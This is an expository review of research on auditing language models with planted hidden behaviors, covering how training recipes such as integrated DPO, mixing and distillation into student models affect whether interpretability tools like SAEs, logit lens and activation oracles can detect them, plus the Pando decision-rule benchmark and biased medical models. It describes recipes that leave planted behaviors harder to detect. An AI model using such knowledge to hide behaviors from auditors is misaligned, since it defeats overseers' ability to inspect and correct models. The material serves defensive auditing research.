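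Unlike averaging activations, SVD truncation adds an amount of *uᵢ* that depends on the input and can be positive on some texts and negative on others. It could therefore preserve the vector in the second toy example, where the average was zero. Petrowitsch and colleagues found a similar advantage with their own method of comparing weights, which mostly still revealed backdoors after training had removed the trace from ordinary text. But their method failed when they permuted the model's hidden units, while the averaging method and *Diff Mining* still worked.

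Even a perfect result with one part per matrix would not show that the model stores the behavior as a direction. A model contains many weight matrices with non-linear steps between them, and small changes to several can combine into a complicated rule. The ICML paper also introduced a method that uses only the models' outputs. It exaggerates the differences between two models' next-token scores, and an auditor reads the resulting text. This performed as well as SVD truncation, so on these targets an auditor could succeed without using the fact that the weight change is concentrated.

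### Whether the direction produces the behavior

Narrow model organisms resemble the easy target in the earlier worked example. They show that fine-tuning on a narrow theme often adds a readable direction to a model's activations, but not whether the planted behavior depends on that direction.

Minder and colleagues' replacement experiment measured how well the models predicted the fine-tuning documents, so it does not show whether the false belief depends on the vector. The vector could make words about baking more probable while the model stores the false oven temperature elsewhere. Removing the vector would then make the documents harder to predict but leave the false belief intact.

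Their work on models trained to give bad advice is weak evidence that the strength of the trace and the amount of misbehavior can vary separately. When the researchers mixed ordinary chats into the training data, the trace weakened, but the models misbehaved almost as much as before. The kind of bad advice affected misbehavior far more than the mixing did. If the constant vector were the main cause, weakening it should have had a larger effect. Some of the trace remained, however, and agents that used it still did better than those that could only ask questions, so the vector may have contributed.

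In subliminal learning, the direction does seem to matter. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) studied student models trained on number sequences from a teacher model whose instructions gave it a particular trait. During training, the students' activations shifted steadily along a single direction, which closely matched the teacher's steering vector for the trait. Activations shifted little along this direction in students trained on numbers from a teacher with neutral instructions. The paper concludes that the trait passes from teacher to student mainly through this direction.

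Researchers could test other model organisms more directly by removing the trace while the model answers questions and checking whether the planted behavior stops. If the submarine model still brought up submarines in military conversations but no longer showed a bias toward them elsewhere, the trace would have revealed the habit without producing it.

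## One behavior planted by different training recipes

If a tool succeeds because narrow fine-tuning leaves a readable trace, its score should change when researchers plant the same behavior in a different way. Ordinary auditing games test this poorly, because a model may be easier to audit only because it shows its behavior more often. AuditBench, for example, did not control for that difference. In July 2026, Szablewski and colleagues reported an experiment that controls for the behavior's strength. They planted three behaviors, including the submarine habit.

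### Seven recipes and 96 students

The other two behaviors were favoring Italian dishes in conversations about food and treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true, such as that the oven should be at 450°F. The researchers planted each behavior in two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. OLMo's developers have published its training data, so outsiders can repeat a stage of its training with altered data.

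Six of the seven recipes give extra training to a finished chat model. They use chat transcripts, invented documents or pairs of answers, and each comes in two versions, one of which adds an equal amount of unrelated text. The method for training on pairs of answers is direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y₊* and a rejected answer *y₋*, it minimizes

−log σ(β [log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x))])

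Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. In the submarine data, the two answers have similar content, but only the preferred one mentions submarines.

The seventh recipe, integrated training, puts such pairs into the DPO stage of OLMo's ordinary training. Gemma was already a finished model, so the researchers added a copy of that stage. For OLMo, submarine pairs made up 1.8 percent of roughly 385,000 pairs, while the extra DPO training without unrelated text used 368 pairs. The researchers consider integrated training more realistic because a natural behavior would presumably also come from a small part of a large and varied dataset.

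They also trained 96 students, each on the answers of a teacher that already had the behavior. Most teachers were models from the main experiment, and the rest were ordinary models with an instruction in the prompt. The teacher and the student always came from different original models to avoid subliminal learning.

### Making the behavior equally strong

For each behavior, a language model judged how many answers to 435 prompts on the relevant topic showed the behavior. The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the recipes gave similar counts. On held-out prompts, most models were within 6 percentage points of the integrated model for the same behavior. The main exceptions were OLMo models that had learned the cake facts from documents, which scored 23 to 24 percent, compared with 31 percent for the integrated model. The OLMo submarine models in the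 main comparison mentioned submarines in 75 to 81 percent of their answers about military topics, up from 21 percent before training.

Matching models' rates to within six percentage points is a loose match when the behavior is rare. The Italian-food versions of OLMo showed their preference in 9.2 to 14.5 percent of answers, compared with 3.0 percent for the original model, so training added about 6 points in one version and nearly 12 in another. Some of the differences in readability between these versions could still come from differences in the strength of the preference.

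Two further checks tested whether the behavior appeared in response to unrelated prompts. On 1,000 such prompts, the models showed it 0.14 percent of the time on average. The researchers also gave a language model samples of ordinary answers to 20 unrelated requests and asked it to guess what was unusual. It almost always failed. It did better on the OLMo models that had learned about submarines from documents, so the researchers excluded those models and related ones from the main results.

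Plain output on unrelated topics therefore did not reveal the behaviors. But an auditor who asked a submarine model a few questions about war would probably notice the habit very quickly. The experiment measures how readable a behavior is before anyone has thought of the right topic, which is a narrower question than whether a tool helps with a full audit.

### Large differences at equal strength

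The researchers gave activation oracles the differences between each model's activations and those of an earlier version of it, again on unrelated prompts. The oracles answered ten general questions about the differences, and a second language model guessed the behavior from the answers. On average, the guesses were right 41.1 percent of the time across all the trained models in the main results, but only 10.8 percent of the time for the integrated models. Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores with both the oracles and steering for nearly every combination of behavior and original model.

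The logit lens, applied to the same kind of difference, gave an even wider range among the OLMo submarine models. In the last layer, words related to the habit received 69 percent of the probability in the model trained on unmixed transcripts and 3 percent in the integrated model. The recipes ranked differently for Italian food, where the integrated model scored highest, at 2.4 percent, and the transcript models reached about 0.1 percent.

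Changing the original model also changed some of the rankings. The rankings for OLMo and Gemma were similar for Italian food but quite different for the cake facts. Szablewski and colleagues write in their summary that readability depends "strongly and unpredictably" on choices made during training.

Chance variation in training seems to be a small part of the explanation. When the researchers shuffled the order of the training data and retrained the OLMo cake models twice, the scores changed little. This evidence is limited, because most tools found so little in the cake models that the scores had little room to vary.

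The origin of the training text mattered more. For most of the submarine models, the researchers rewrote answers from existing datasets. They trained another set on prompts and answers that a language model wrote from scratch, and these models were generally harder to interpret, although they showed the habit about as often. Recipes therefore differ in more than whether they use transcripts, documents or pairs. Even comparing integrated with extra DPO training doesn't isolate a single change, because integrated training also used larger batches and usually a lower learning rate.

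The students were harder still. Oracle-based guesses were right for 16.3 percent of them on average, with large differences between teachers:

| Models | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| All trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated models | 10.8% |
| All students of trained models | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained teachers | 5.6% |

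All the students learned from transcripts, whatever their teacher had learned from, so the gap between 28.9 and 5.6 percent must come from something in the teachers' answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the data used to train the teachers had an unnatural style, which helped make the teachers readable. A teacher's answers express the habit in the teacher's usual style, so the student does not pick up the unnatural one. This is plausible, but the teacher's usual style is also foreign to a student from a different model family, and nobody has tested the explanation directly.

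Students were much more readable when their teachers were only given an instruction in the prompt, so learning from another model's answers does not always hide a behavior. Some of these students are hard to compare with the others because they also showed the behavior on unrelated prompts or revealed it in ordinary text.

After integrated training and distillation, the oracles and the linear tools both did badly. The activations on unrelated prompts probably contained little about the behavior in any form, because the oracles might still have found it if training had only moved it from a direction into a non-linear form. However, an oracle could also miss something unlike its own training examples.

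### Mixing in unrelated text

Earlier experiments found that adding unrelated text to the training data reliably weakened the trace in the average activation difference. Szablewski and colleagues compared eight pairs of OLMo models that differed in whether unrelated text was mixed into the training data. Mixing substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two pairs, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Readability with the logit lens tended to be lower in the mixed models, but many of the scores were too close to noise to count.

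Matching the strength of the behavior may explain part of the disagreement. If mixing makes a model learn a behavior less well, an experiment without matching will also find a weaker trace. Szablewski and colleagues trained until the behavior was equally common. For the cake facts, mixed DPO used 13,504 examples, about half on cakes, while unmixed DPO used 2,688. The mixed model therefore saw more than twice as many examples of the behavior, which could have restored the trace.

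Mixing in unrelated data also seems less likely to work in DPO. In ordinary text prediction, unrelated text penalizes a constant bias toward a word such as "submarine". In DPO, the bias lowers the probability of both answers in an unrelated pair by similar amounts. The difference between them, which DPO trains on, hardly changes, so unrelated pairs would do little to remove the bias. Eight comparisons are too few to test this explanation, but if it is right, dilution alone may not explain why the integrated models were so hard to interpret.

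About 36 percent of the main dataset of unrelated text used for mixing was duplicates, so the models may have seen less varied text than intended. The researchers noticed the duplicates only after the experiments.

### Sparse autoencoders on the wrong prompts

SAEs performed so poorly that the researchers left them out of the main results. They used a ready-made SAE with 16,384 features for one layer of Gemma, and a judge who knew the behavior marked which feature labels were relevant to it. To estimate how many features would seem relevant by chance, they applied the submarine judge to the Italian-food models and the Italian-food judge to the submarine models. On 50 general prompts, only one of twelve models exceeded this noise floor, with 6.2 percent of features marked relevant compared with 5.7 percent by chance.

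Prompts about military topics that did not mention submarines gave a different result. Here the judge counted only features about submarines, and all five submarine models exceeded the noise floor when the researchers ranked features by how much training had increased their activity. The SAE evidently had features for the habit, but a list made from general prompts rarely included them.

The practical objection to the SAEs still holds, because an auditor would have to think of military topics first. But their failure on general prompts is poor evidence against the sparse assumption, which predicts that a submarine feature will be inactive in a conversation about gardening. Seven control scores are also too few to estimate the noise floor precisely, so a narrow margin such as 6.2 against 5.7 percent is little evidence either way.

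### Criteria for a realistic organism

Two models can show a behavior equally often even if one has become much worse at everything else. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* calls for more natural model organisms and tests existing ones for damage, including losses in general knowledge and instruction following. The extent of the damage is disputed, and one commenter on the work described most of the evidence for it as "quite weak".

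Wang and colleagues propose a fuller set of criteria. A model organism should show the planted behavior when the trigger is present and rarely otherwise. It should keep the original model's abilities, which they measure with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and MT-Bench, a test of chat quality. Its reasoning and activations should also look natural.

To score the naturalness of its reasoning, they ask a language model to tell the organism's solutions to math problems from the original model's. If the judge is right in a fraction *a* of cases, the score is

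min(2(1 − a), 1)

If the judge can only guess, *a* is 0.5 and the score is a perfect 1. For activations, the researchers apply Patchscope to the average activation difference on ordinary text. The score is then the share of tokens that do not reveal the behavior.

Wang and colleagues first applied the criteria to 80 of the model organisms that Zhong and colleagues had trained to say yes or no to a car purchase according to a hidden rule. These models kept 86 percent of the original model's chat score, but their reasoning scored only 0.47 because the judge recognized it about 77 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues then used DPO to train a new version of each from the same original model, requiring at least 95 percent accuracy on the same rule. The new versions scored better on both chat and reasoning, and the judge's accuracy fell to roughly 55 percent.

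The researchers used the 80 pairs to test whether a tool works better on a less damaged model. For each pair, an agent with a given tool tried to work out the rule, and the researchers compared the change in its accuracy with the changes in the four scores for ability and naturalness. For the logit lens, the score changes explained 25 percent of the variation beyond what the depth of the rule explained. The agent tended to gain most where MMLU and MT-Bench scores had improved most. Most other tools showed no reliable relationship.

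Comparing pairs avoids mistaking the effect of an easier rule for an effect of the model's benchmark scores. Among the original 80 models, those with higher MMLU and MT-Bench scores seemed easier to investigate with almost every tool. But the same was true for an agent that had no tool and saw only ten of the model's decisions, and the model's scores could hardly have helped that agent. Wang and colleagues traced the pattern to the rules. Rules in which one attribute of the car nearly settles the answer are both easier to guess and less damaging for a model to learn. Once the researchers accounted for this, none of the correlations remained significant. In the comparison of pairs, where the rule is the same before and after, the agent without a tool showed no relationship, as expected.

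In one pair, retraining may have made the car's brand easier to find in the logit lens output. The rule depended largely on brand, and most BMWs got a "no". In six such cases, "BMW" ranked about 23rd on average among the tokens the logit lens returned before retraining, and about 8th after. Agents with the old output usually concluded that only the price mattered, while those with the new output usually named both brand and price. The agents' average accuracy rose from 56 to 76 percent.

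### The correlation of 0.76

Wang and colleagues also tested 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo models. Within each behavior, the models' logit-lens scores correlated with their scores for MMLU (rank correlation 0.76), chat quality (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58). This appears to contradict the earlier study, in which the integrated models, supposedly the most realistic, were often the hardest to interpret.

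The studies use "realistic" in different senses. Szablewski and colleagues apply it to how a model acquired its behavior, whereas Wang and colleagues mean that the trained model still resembles the original. A model could meet either standard without the other. Integrated training on bad data might damage a model, and a carefully tuned amount of narrow training might leave one almost unchanged. Biologists' model organisms raise the same issue, and philosophers ask how an organism represents other systems and what justifies choosing it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Model Organisms*, 2026).

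A difference in definitions does not explain this conflict, though, because the integrated models also do well on Wang and colleagues' criteria. The one with the cake facts counts as realistic by both standards. It scored 39.3 percent on MMLU, compared with 38.6 percent for the original OLMo, and the judge recognized its reasoning only 51 percent of the time.

The conflict comes mainly from what the logit lens receives. The correlation of 0.76 holds only when the lens reads a model's raw activations. When it reads the difference from an earlier model, the correlation with MMLU is 0.16 and could easily be zero. For activation oracles, the correlations are slightly negative and also compatible with zero. Szablewski and colleagues' own measurements on the OLMo submarine models show how much the input matters:

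| Recipe | Answers that mention submarines | Logit lens on the difference, last layer | Logit lens on raw activations, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% | 0.081% |
| Extra DPO, mixed | 77.5% | 9.5% | 0.051% |
| Extra DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 20.8% | 0.054% |
| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 16.2% | 0.024% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 68.7% | 0.024% |

The recipes rank in roughly opposite orders in the last two columns. Integrated training ranks last on the difference and first on raw activations, so the same five models could support either study's conclusion about realistic models.

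The last column deserves less weight than the other because all its probabilities are below 0.1%, and Szablewski and colleagues found no reading of raw activations above the noise floor at that column's layer. Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement and got similarly small values. In the integrated model, 12 of the 20 relevant tokens they list from the middle layer were "/sub", which might come from a file path as easily as from "submarine".

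Wang and colleagues point out that the training recipes explain most of the correlation between MMLU and logit-lens scores. Nine of the 19 models learned from pairs of answers through DPO, and ten learned from transcripts or documents. The DPO models usually scored higher on both measures, so something about DPO other than general knowledge might raise the logit-lens scores.

An important comparison with the original OLMo is missing. DPO leaves a model closer to its starting point, and the original already mentioned submarines in a fifth of its answers about military topics. If the logit lens produced the same tokens from the original's raw activations as from those of the DPO models, the tokens would reflect what was there before training planted the habit. The 80 retrained car-purchase models are much better evidence that damage can make the logit lens less useful, because an agent had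 to use the lens output to predict decisions.

The two findings may be compatible. The car-purchase agent looked at activations while the model was applying its rule, but the lottery study mostly looked for traces of a behavior on unrelated prompts. Gentler training could leave less of a trace on an unrelated prompt, such as one about a soup recipe, and still preserve a clearer representation of submarines in a discussion of war. Neither study tested this on the same models with the same tool.

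### Biases in medical answers

Wang and colleagues come closer to a full audit in experiments with their own medical models. Besides the bias toward diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, they planted biases toward aggressive treatment for young patients and low doses for Asian patients, each in separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Because the training covered only the choice of answer, any reasoning the models wrote came from the original model's abilities. Of 603 trained versions, 163 showed their bias often enough with the trigger and rarely enough without it.

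Some of these versions came from merging, which moves a trained model partway back to its original. If *W₀* are the original weights and *W₁* the trained ones, the merged weights are

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

In one model with the age bias, setting *q* to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before and restored some of the medical knowledge lost in training. DPO also preserved more medical knowledge than training directly on the chosen answers. Adding ordinary chat made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the formatting or style of the added text. Added chat can therefore make a model organism more realistic by varying its training data, but also make it resemble the original less.

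An AI auditor then saw ten of each model's answers and could question the model further. In some runs it could also use honesty steering, the Jacobian lens or SAEs. It did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias. The models' written reasoning appears to explain much of this difference. When they gave a biased answer, they openly used the patient's race in 79 percent of cases, gender in 44 percent and age in 9 percent.

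All three tools improved the auditor's score on race, but steering lowered its score on age. In one model, the average age score fell from 3.11 to 1.00 on a five-point scale. After a steered answer included a made-up prescription for lithium, the auditor looked for a bias toward lithium in patients with bipolar disorder and never tested whether the patient's age had an effect.

The relationship between realism and readability depended on the bias. Among models with the race bias, those with better medical knowledge produced more relevant tokens in the Jacobian lens, with a correlation of 0.49. Among models with the gender or age bias, those with better chat quality produced fewer, with correlations of −0.40 and −0.49 respectively. Of 60 correlations between the realism criteria and the auditor's scores, only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and that was for an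 auditor without white-box tools. These results give little support to a general rule that models closer to the original are easier or harder to audit.

### What changing the recipe can test

A commenter on *Three Types of Model Organism* distinguishes worst-case organisms, which should be at least as hard as any real problem but need not look realistic, from organisms that are built to resemble the real case and need not be hard. Distilled students seem most useful as worst cases. A tool that succeeds on them would be impressive, and one that fails may still work on a natural behavior.

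Using several recipes also addresses the problem of eleven successes that all come from one way of training. Suppose a skeptic thinks a tool finds only the side effects of narrow fine-tuning. If the tool also finds the submarine habit in integrated models and students, that explanation becomes less probable. This is the kind of new evidence Schupbach describes, and matching the strength of the behavior makes it more convincing. The existing results give the skeptic a good case against several tools.

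It is harder to draw conclusions about the linear assumption. We can extend the earlier toy formula for the change in a model's activation on text *x* to include the submarine habit:

δ(x) = c + m(x)d + ε(x)

As before, *c* is the constant trace and ε(x) is noise. In the new term, *m(x)* is 1 on military topics and 0 elsewhere, and *d* is the change that makes the model mention submarines. Two recipes could produce the same *m(x)* and *d*, and so the same behavior, but different values of *c*. On unrelated prompts *m(x)* is 0, so a tool can only read *c*. The tool would then succeed with one recipe and fail with the other, although both models store the behavior as a direction.

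If *m(x)d* were replaced with a complicated non-linear change that is also absent from unrelated prompts and produces the same answers about war, the tool's scores would stay the same. Comparing recipes this way can therefore show how much a score depends on the constant trace, but not whether the rest of the behavior is linear. Reading activations on relevant prompts, as in the clinical audits, would help, but the clinical models do not include matched pairs that differ in how they store the bias.

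To test the linear assumption directly, researchers could plant the version of the habit that depends on the user sounding either hurried or formal, but not both. They would give one group of models extra training to make this combined condition available as a direction in the layers the auditor can read. They would penalize the other group during training whenever a linear probe could detect the combined condition in those layers. The researchers would match the two groups on how often the habit appears, how much it leaks into other topics and how well the models keep their general abilities. They would then ask auditors to predict when each model will mention submarines. If a linear tool helped only with the first group and a non-linear reader helped with both, the most likely reason would be the difference in how the two groups store the condition.

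## Recovering a known decision rule from ten examples

*Pando*, the April 2026 experiment whose models decide on car purchases, already scores auditors on how well they predict individual decisions. Zhong and colleagues planted rules they could write down exactly, so they could check whether a tool picks out the parts of an input that matter to a decision. They also controlled how much an auditor could learn just by asking the model. The experiment doesn't compare models that store a rule as a direction with models that store it some other way.

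### A tree and an input

Each model answers one kind of yes-or-no question: whether to buy a car, watch a film or violate a safety policy. Every input has ten named fields, five binary and five numeric. The hidden rule is a decision tree that tests one to four of these fields in turn, and the number of tests is the tree's depth.

The paper illustrates this with a depth-three tree for the policy question. In one input, oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is 90 out of 100. The tree branches on these three fields, and because the risk is above 70, the answer is yes. The other seven fields, including a user trust score of 22, do not affect the answer.

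Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100,000 examples per model, written in about a thousand wordings. They kept a model only if it followed its rule at least 95 percent of the time in a wording absent from training. This gave 720 models, 20 for each combination of three subjects, four depths and three ways of handling explanations.

Many of the rules are simpler than their depth suggests, because the researchers assigned the answers at the ends of the branches at random. A depth-two tree has four endings, each covering about a quarter of the inputs, so two of them must be "yes" to keep the answers balanced. If both branches split the second field at the same value, four of the six ways to choose those two endings make the answer depend on a single field. In the other two, the answer depends on whether two conditions match, as in the submarine habit, which requires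 a user to sound hurried or formal but not both. Wang and colleagues found that one field was enough to reproduce 10 of the 20 depth-two rules they examined.

To investigate a model, an agent receives ten random inputs with the model's decisions, and possibly one tool's output for the same ten inputs. All the tools therefore work from the same inputs, unlike in AuditBench. GPT-5.1 writes a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies it to 90 further inputs. The score is the share of those inputs for which GPT-4.1 correctly predicts the model's decision.

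### When asking would have been enough

When a tool helps an agent find a rule that the model would have stated if asked, the agent's improvement doesn't show that looking inside the model was necessary. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder. The secret-keeping models were an example, because Cywiński and colleagues could often extract the secrets more reliably by prompting than with white-box tools.

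*Pando* controls for this by training models under three conditions. In the faithful condition, models learn to follow each answer with the true reason, such as "yes, because" oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. In the second condition, they learn to answer only yes or no. In the misleading condition, they give the correct answer but take their reason from a different tree, which shares no fields with the real one. The misleading model in the illustration would say that the user is unauthorized, the request is complex and the trust score is below 50, which are all true of the input but did not affect the decision.

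An agent can get the reason by starting the model's reply with its known answer and the word "because", then letting the model write ten more tokens.

The paper also proves a limit on how much a tool can add. Let *D* be the ten inputs and decisions, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's decision on it. Write Acc* for the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets. Then

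0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term *I* is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already knows the examples, the explanation and the new input. The tool's gain is at most the square root of half of *I*.

In the proof, the best predictor always picks the more probable answer, so it is right with probability ½ + |η − ½|, where η is the probability of "yes". The tool's output may change η, but accuracy can't rise by more than the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then sets an upper limit on the average change based on how much information the output gives about the answer.

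If a faithful explanation states the whole rule, the new input determines the decision, so a tool adds no information about it and can't improve on the best predictor, however well it describes the model's internals. Otherwise, the limit is loose, since it allows a gain of 4.7 percentage points from only 2 × 0.047² ≈ 0.0044 nats (about 0.006 bits) of information per prediction.

The limit applies to ideal predictors. A real agent can gain from a tool that adds no information, because the output may draw the agent's attention to a pattern it missed in the ten decisions. Some gain of this kind was possible in *Pando*. In the condition without explanations, a program that generated 200,000 random trees, discarded those that contradicted the ten decisions and predicted by a vote of the rest was right 77.1 percent of the time. The language-model agent scored 75.0 percent with the same decisions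 and no tool, although the program had the advantage of being designed for rules that are trees.

### What improved the predictions

The most successful tool was relevance patching, a variant of gradient attribution that changes the backward calculation through some of the model's non-linear parts. The SAE tool in the table also used gradients, to rank SAE features by their influence on the decision.

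| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | No explanations | Faithful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Ordinary gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

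Each figure is an average over 240 models, with a 90 percent confidence interval of about ±2 points. The models' rules vary greatly in difficulty, which widens these intervals, but every agent got the same models and examples within a condition. The advantage of relevance patching over no tool also held for all three subjects. A single audit is very unreliable. When Wang and colleagues ran the relevance-patching agent five times on one depth-three model, its accuracy ranged from 47 to 87 percent.

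Prompting for a reason worked best when the reasons were true, but was worse than using no tool when they were false. Only the prompting agent saw the reasons, so the faithful column compares having a tool to having an explanation. It does not measure how much the tool would help an agent that already had the explanation, which is the quantity in the proof.

*Pando: A Controlled Benchmark for Interpretability Methods*, a recap by one of the paper's authors, acknowledges that models trained on data without explanations sometimes gave relevant information when asked for a reason. This may be why the prompting agent scored slightly higher on these models than the agent that had only the ten decisions.

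Relevance patching was better at identifying the right fields than its accuracy suggests. Zhong and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that the agent names:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Without explanations, the average F1 score was 78.4 percent with relevance patching, 63.2 percent with SAEs and 61.6 percent with no tool. On depth-four trees, relevance patching raised the F1 score from 34.0 to 56.7 percent, but accuracy rose only from 57.2 to 60.8 percent. A tree of that depth has 16 endings, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them, so an agent may know every relevant field and still have to guess much of the rule.

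### Fields that matter and fields that are present

Most of the tools did not help, and their outputs for one of the simplest models show why. That model's rule was to buy a car if it was used. One input described a used white 2016 BMW with eight seats and a price of $37,259. Relevance patching scored the car's condition highest, at 7.85, followed by price at 6.82. Color came last at 0.91.

The logit lens mostly returned punctuation in the early layers and "yes" from the middle layers onward, which the agent already knew. The gradient-ranked SAE features had labels about code structure, legal standards and "artistic or cultural expressions". Another version selected SAE features with labels related to cars. In one layer, these included one for condition, with a score of 40.6, and one for model year, with a score of 40.3. Both described the input well, but the agent could not tell from them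 that only the condition mattered.

Zhong and colleagues looked for this pattern across the 80 car-purchase models trained without explanations. They turned each tool's output into a score for each of the five two-valued fields. They then asked how much of the variation in the scores they could explain by knowing which field it was, how much more by knowing the field's value, and how much more again by knowing whether the hidden rule used it. The last quantity is

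ΔR² = R²(field, value, in rule) − R²(field, value)

where R² is the explained share of the variation.

| Tool | Which field it is | Added by its value | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Ordinary gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features, favoring rare ones | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

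The gradient methods mainly tracked which fields influenced the decision. The results from the logit lens and the SAE list that favored rare features depended mainly on the field itself, regardless of what the model did with it. For example, the car's condition appeared in that SAE list's labels about 110 times per input when the rule ignored it and about 123 times when the rule used it. Color never appeared in either case.

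The last row is harder to interpret. The researchers scored SAEs by finding features whose labels mentioned a field, but the labels of gradient-ranked features hardly ever did, so the score was nearly always zero and couldn't vary with anything. The features might still have responded to the relevant fields even though their labels didn't name them.

### Sparse rules and sparse activations

The decision rule in *Pando* is sparse in a different sense from the one SAEs assume, so its sparsity does not necessarily make it a good fit for them. The rule uses at most four of ten fields, and the same fields settle every decision. SAEs assume that only a few features are active on any one input, but these can include features with no effect on the decision. A model that reads the description of a car may well represent its color even if color never affects whether to buy.

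A small example separates the two. Suppose all ten fields have two possible values, and a model stores each value as its own direction. It also has a direction for "yes":

h(x) = Σⱼ d(j, xⱼ) + y(x) d_yes

Here *d(j, xⱼ)* is the direction for the value of field *j*, and *y(x)* is 1 if the decision is yes and 0 otherwise. The model also has thousands of features for other subjects, which are inactive. It satisfies the linear and sparse assumptions, with ten or eleven active features on every input.

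Suppose one copy is trained to buy used cars and another to buy white cars. Given a used white car, a perfect SAE returns the same ten field values and "yes" for both. Across ten inputs, the agent would notice that the "yes" feature accompanies used cars in the first copy, but the decisions already show that. The agent could work out everything in the SAE's output from the examples, so the information term in the bound is zero, and a correct description of the activations can't improve the best possible predictions.

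Conversely, a rule with many inputs can produce very sparse activations, at least in a late layer. For example, a rule could depend on a weighted sum of all ten fields, and the model could store the result as a single active feature.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that, on real activations, an official SAE for Gemma 2 2B has about 89 active features on average and leaves about 27 percent of the variance unexplained. Even if one of those features corresponds to a relevant field, an agent still has to pick it out. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found that manipulating some SAE features with clear meanings did not have the expected effect on the model, so an active feature may not be one that the model uses.

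In the small example, the two rules differ in how the model gets from the field features to "yes". A gradient through an earlier layer could reveal this difference because it measures each feature's influence on the decision. The example therefore explains why a plain list of active features might not help, but not why gradient-ranked features also failed in *Pando*.

Even the rules about whether two conditions match do not by themselves test the linear assumption, because a model could store whether they match as a direction. Zhong and colleagues did not check how their models stored this information, so a linear tool's failure on these rules would not show that the storage was non-linear.

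### Why the SAEs may have failed

The SAEs came from *Gemma Scope*, a public collection trained on Gemma 2 before its chat training. Zhong and colleagues applied them to versions of the chat model that had been further fine-tuned on a hidden rule, so the SAEs might have lacked features for what the models had learned.

Chat training alone doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) replaced activations with SAE reconstructions, which increased the loss on text prediction by 0.86 for the original Gemma 2 2B and 0.89 for the chat version. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports similar results for the 9B model and suggests that chat training mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied a different type of language model and also found that SAEs carried over to the chat version, except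 in the deepest layer.

Planting a rule by fine-tuning might also change activations in ways that existing SAEs reconstruct poorly. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on general instructions and passed the resulting changes in activation through the *Gemma Scope* SAEs. In every layer tested, the reconstruction error was larger than the change itself. SAEs trained on such changes had errors between 34 and 65 percent of the size of the change. This suggests that the original SAEs may lack the right features, but the comparison is unfair to them because they learned to reconstruct whole activations. Their reconstructions include a constant suited to whole activations, which could produce large errors on a difference between activations even if the right features existed.

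Zhong and colleagues tried to keep their models closer to the original by mixing general text into the training data, but this did not help the SAEs much. On trees of depth one to three, agents with SAEs scored 82.5 percent when the mixture contained chat data and 80.1 percent when it contained web text, compared with 83.0 and 78.4 percent for agents with no tool. Mixing may not have brought the models closer to the original at all. When Wang and colleagues tested one mixed model at each depth, chat quality was about 6 out of 10 with chat data and 4.7 with web text, compared with about 6.6 without mixing and 7.5 for the original. Wang and colleagues' later retraining, which seemed to make the logit lens more useful, preserved the original abilities better.

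Training new SAEs on the fine-tuned models would be a more direct test. According to the recap, the researchers avoided this because of the cost and because relevant training data could effectively show the agent more of the model's decisions. New SAEs might not be more useful anyway. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs trained on fine-tuned models reconstructed activations more accurately, but SAEs trained on the original models were far better for detecting machine-written text.

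Poor labels seem at least as likely an explanation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that automatic methods usually describe the inputs on which a feature is active, although some features are easier to describe by their effect on the output. An agent looking for a decision rule needs to know both what activates a feature and what effect it has. *SAEExplainer* (2026) scores labels separately for each, using steering to test whether a label matches the feature's effect. Zhong and colleagues found little difference in accuracy among several ways of choosing and ranking features, but they used automatic labels throughout, so their trials provide little evidence about whether better labels would have helped.

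The agent may also have struggled with the amount of output, since the gradient-ranked tool listed about 20 features in each of 26 layers for every input. Zhong and colleagues asked an AI coding agent to improve the method, and it tried 78 versions over about 25 hours. The best version combined relevance patching with the model's stated reasons and simple candidate rules. It reached 82.7 percent on car purchases, compared with 80.7 percent for relevance patching alone. The coding agent tried several kinds of SAE features and discarded them all, which makes it less likely that the problem was simply formatting, but it did not produce new labels or new SAEs.

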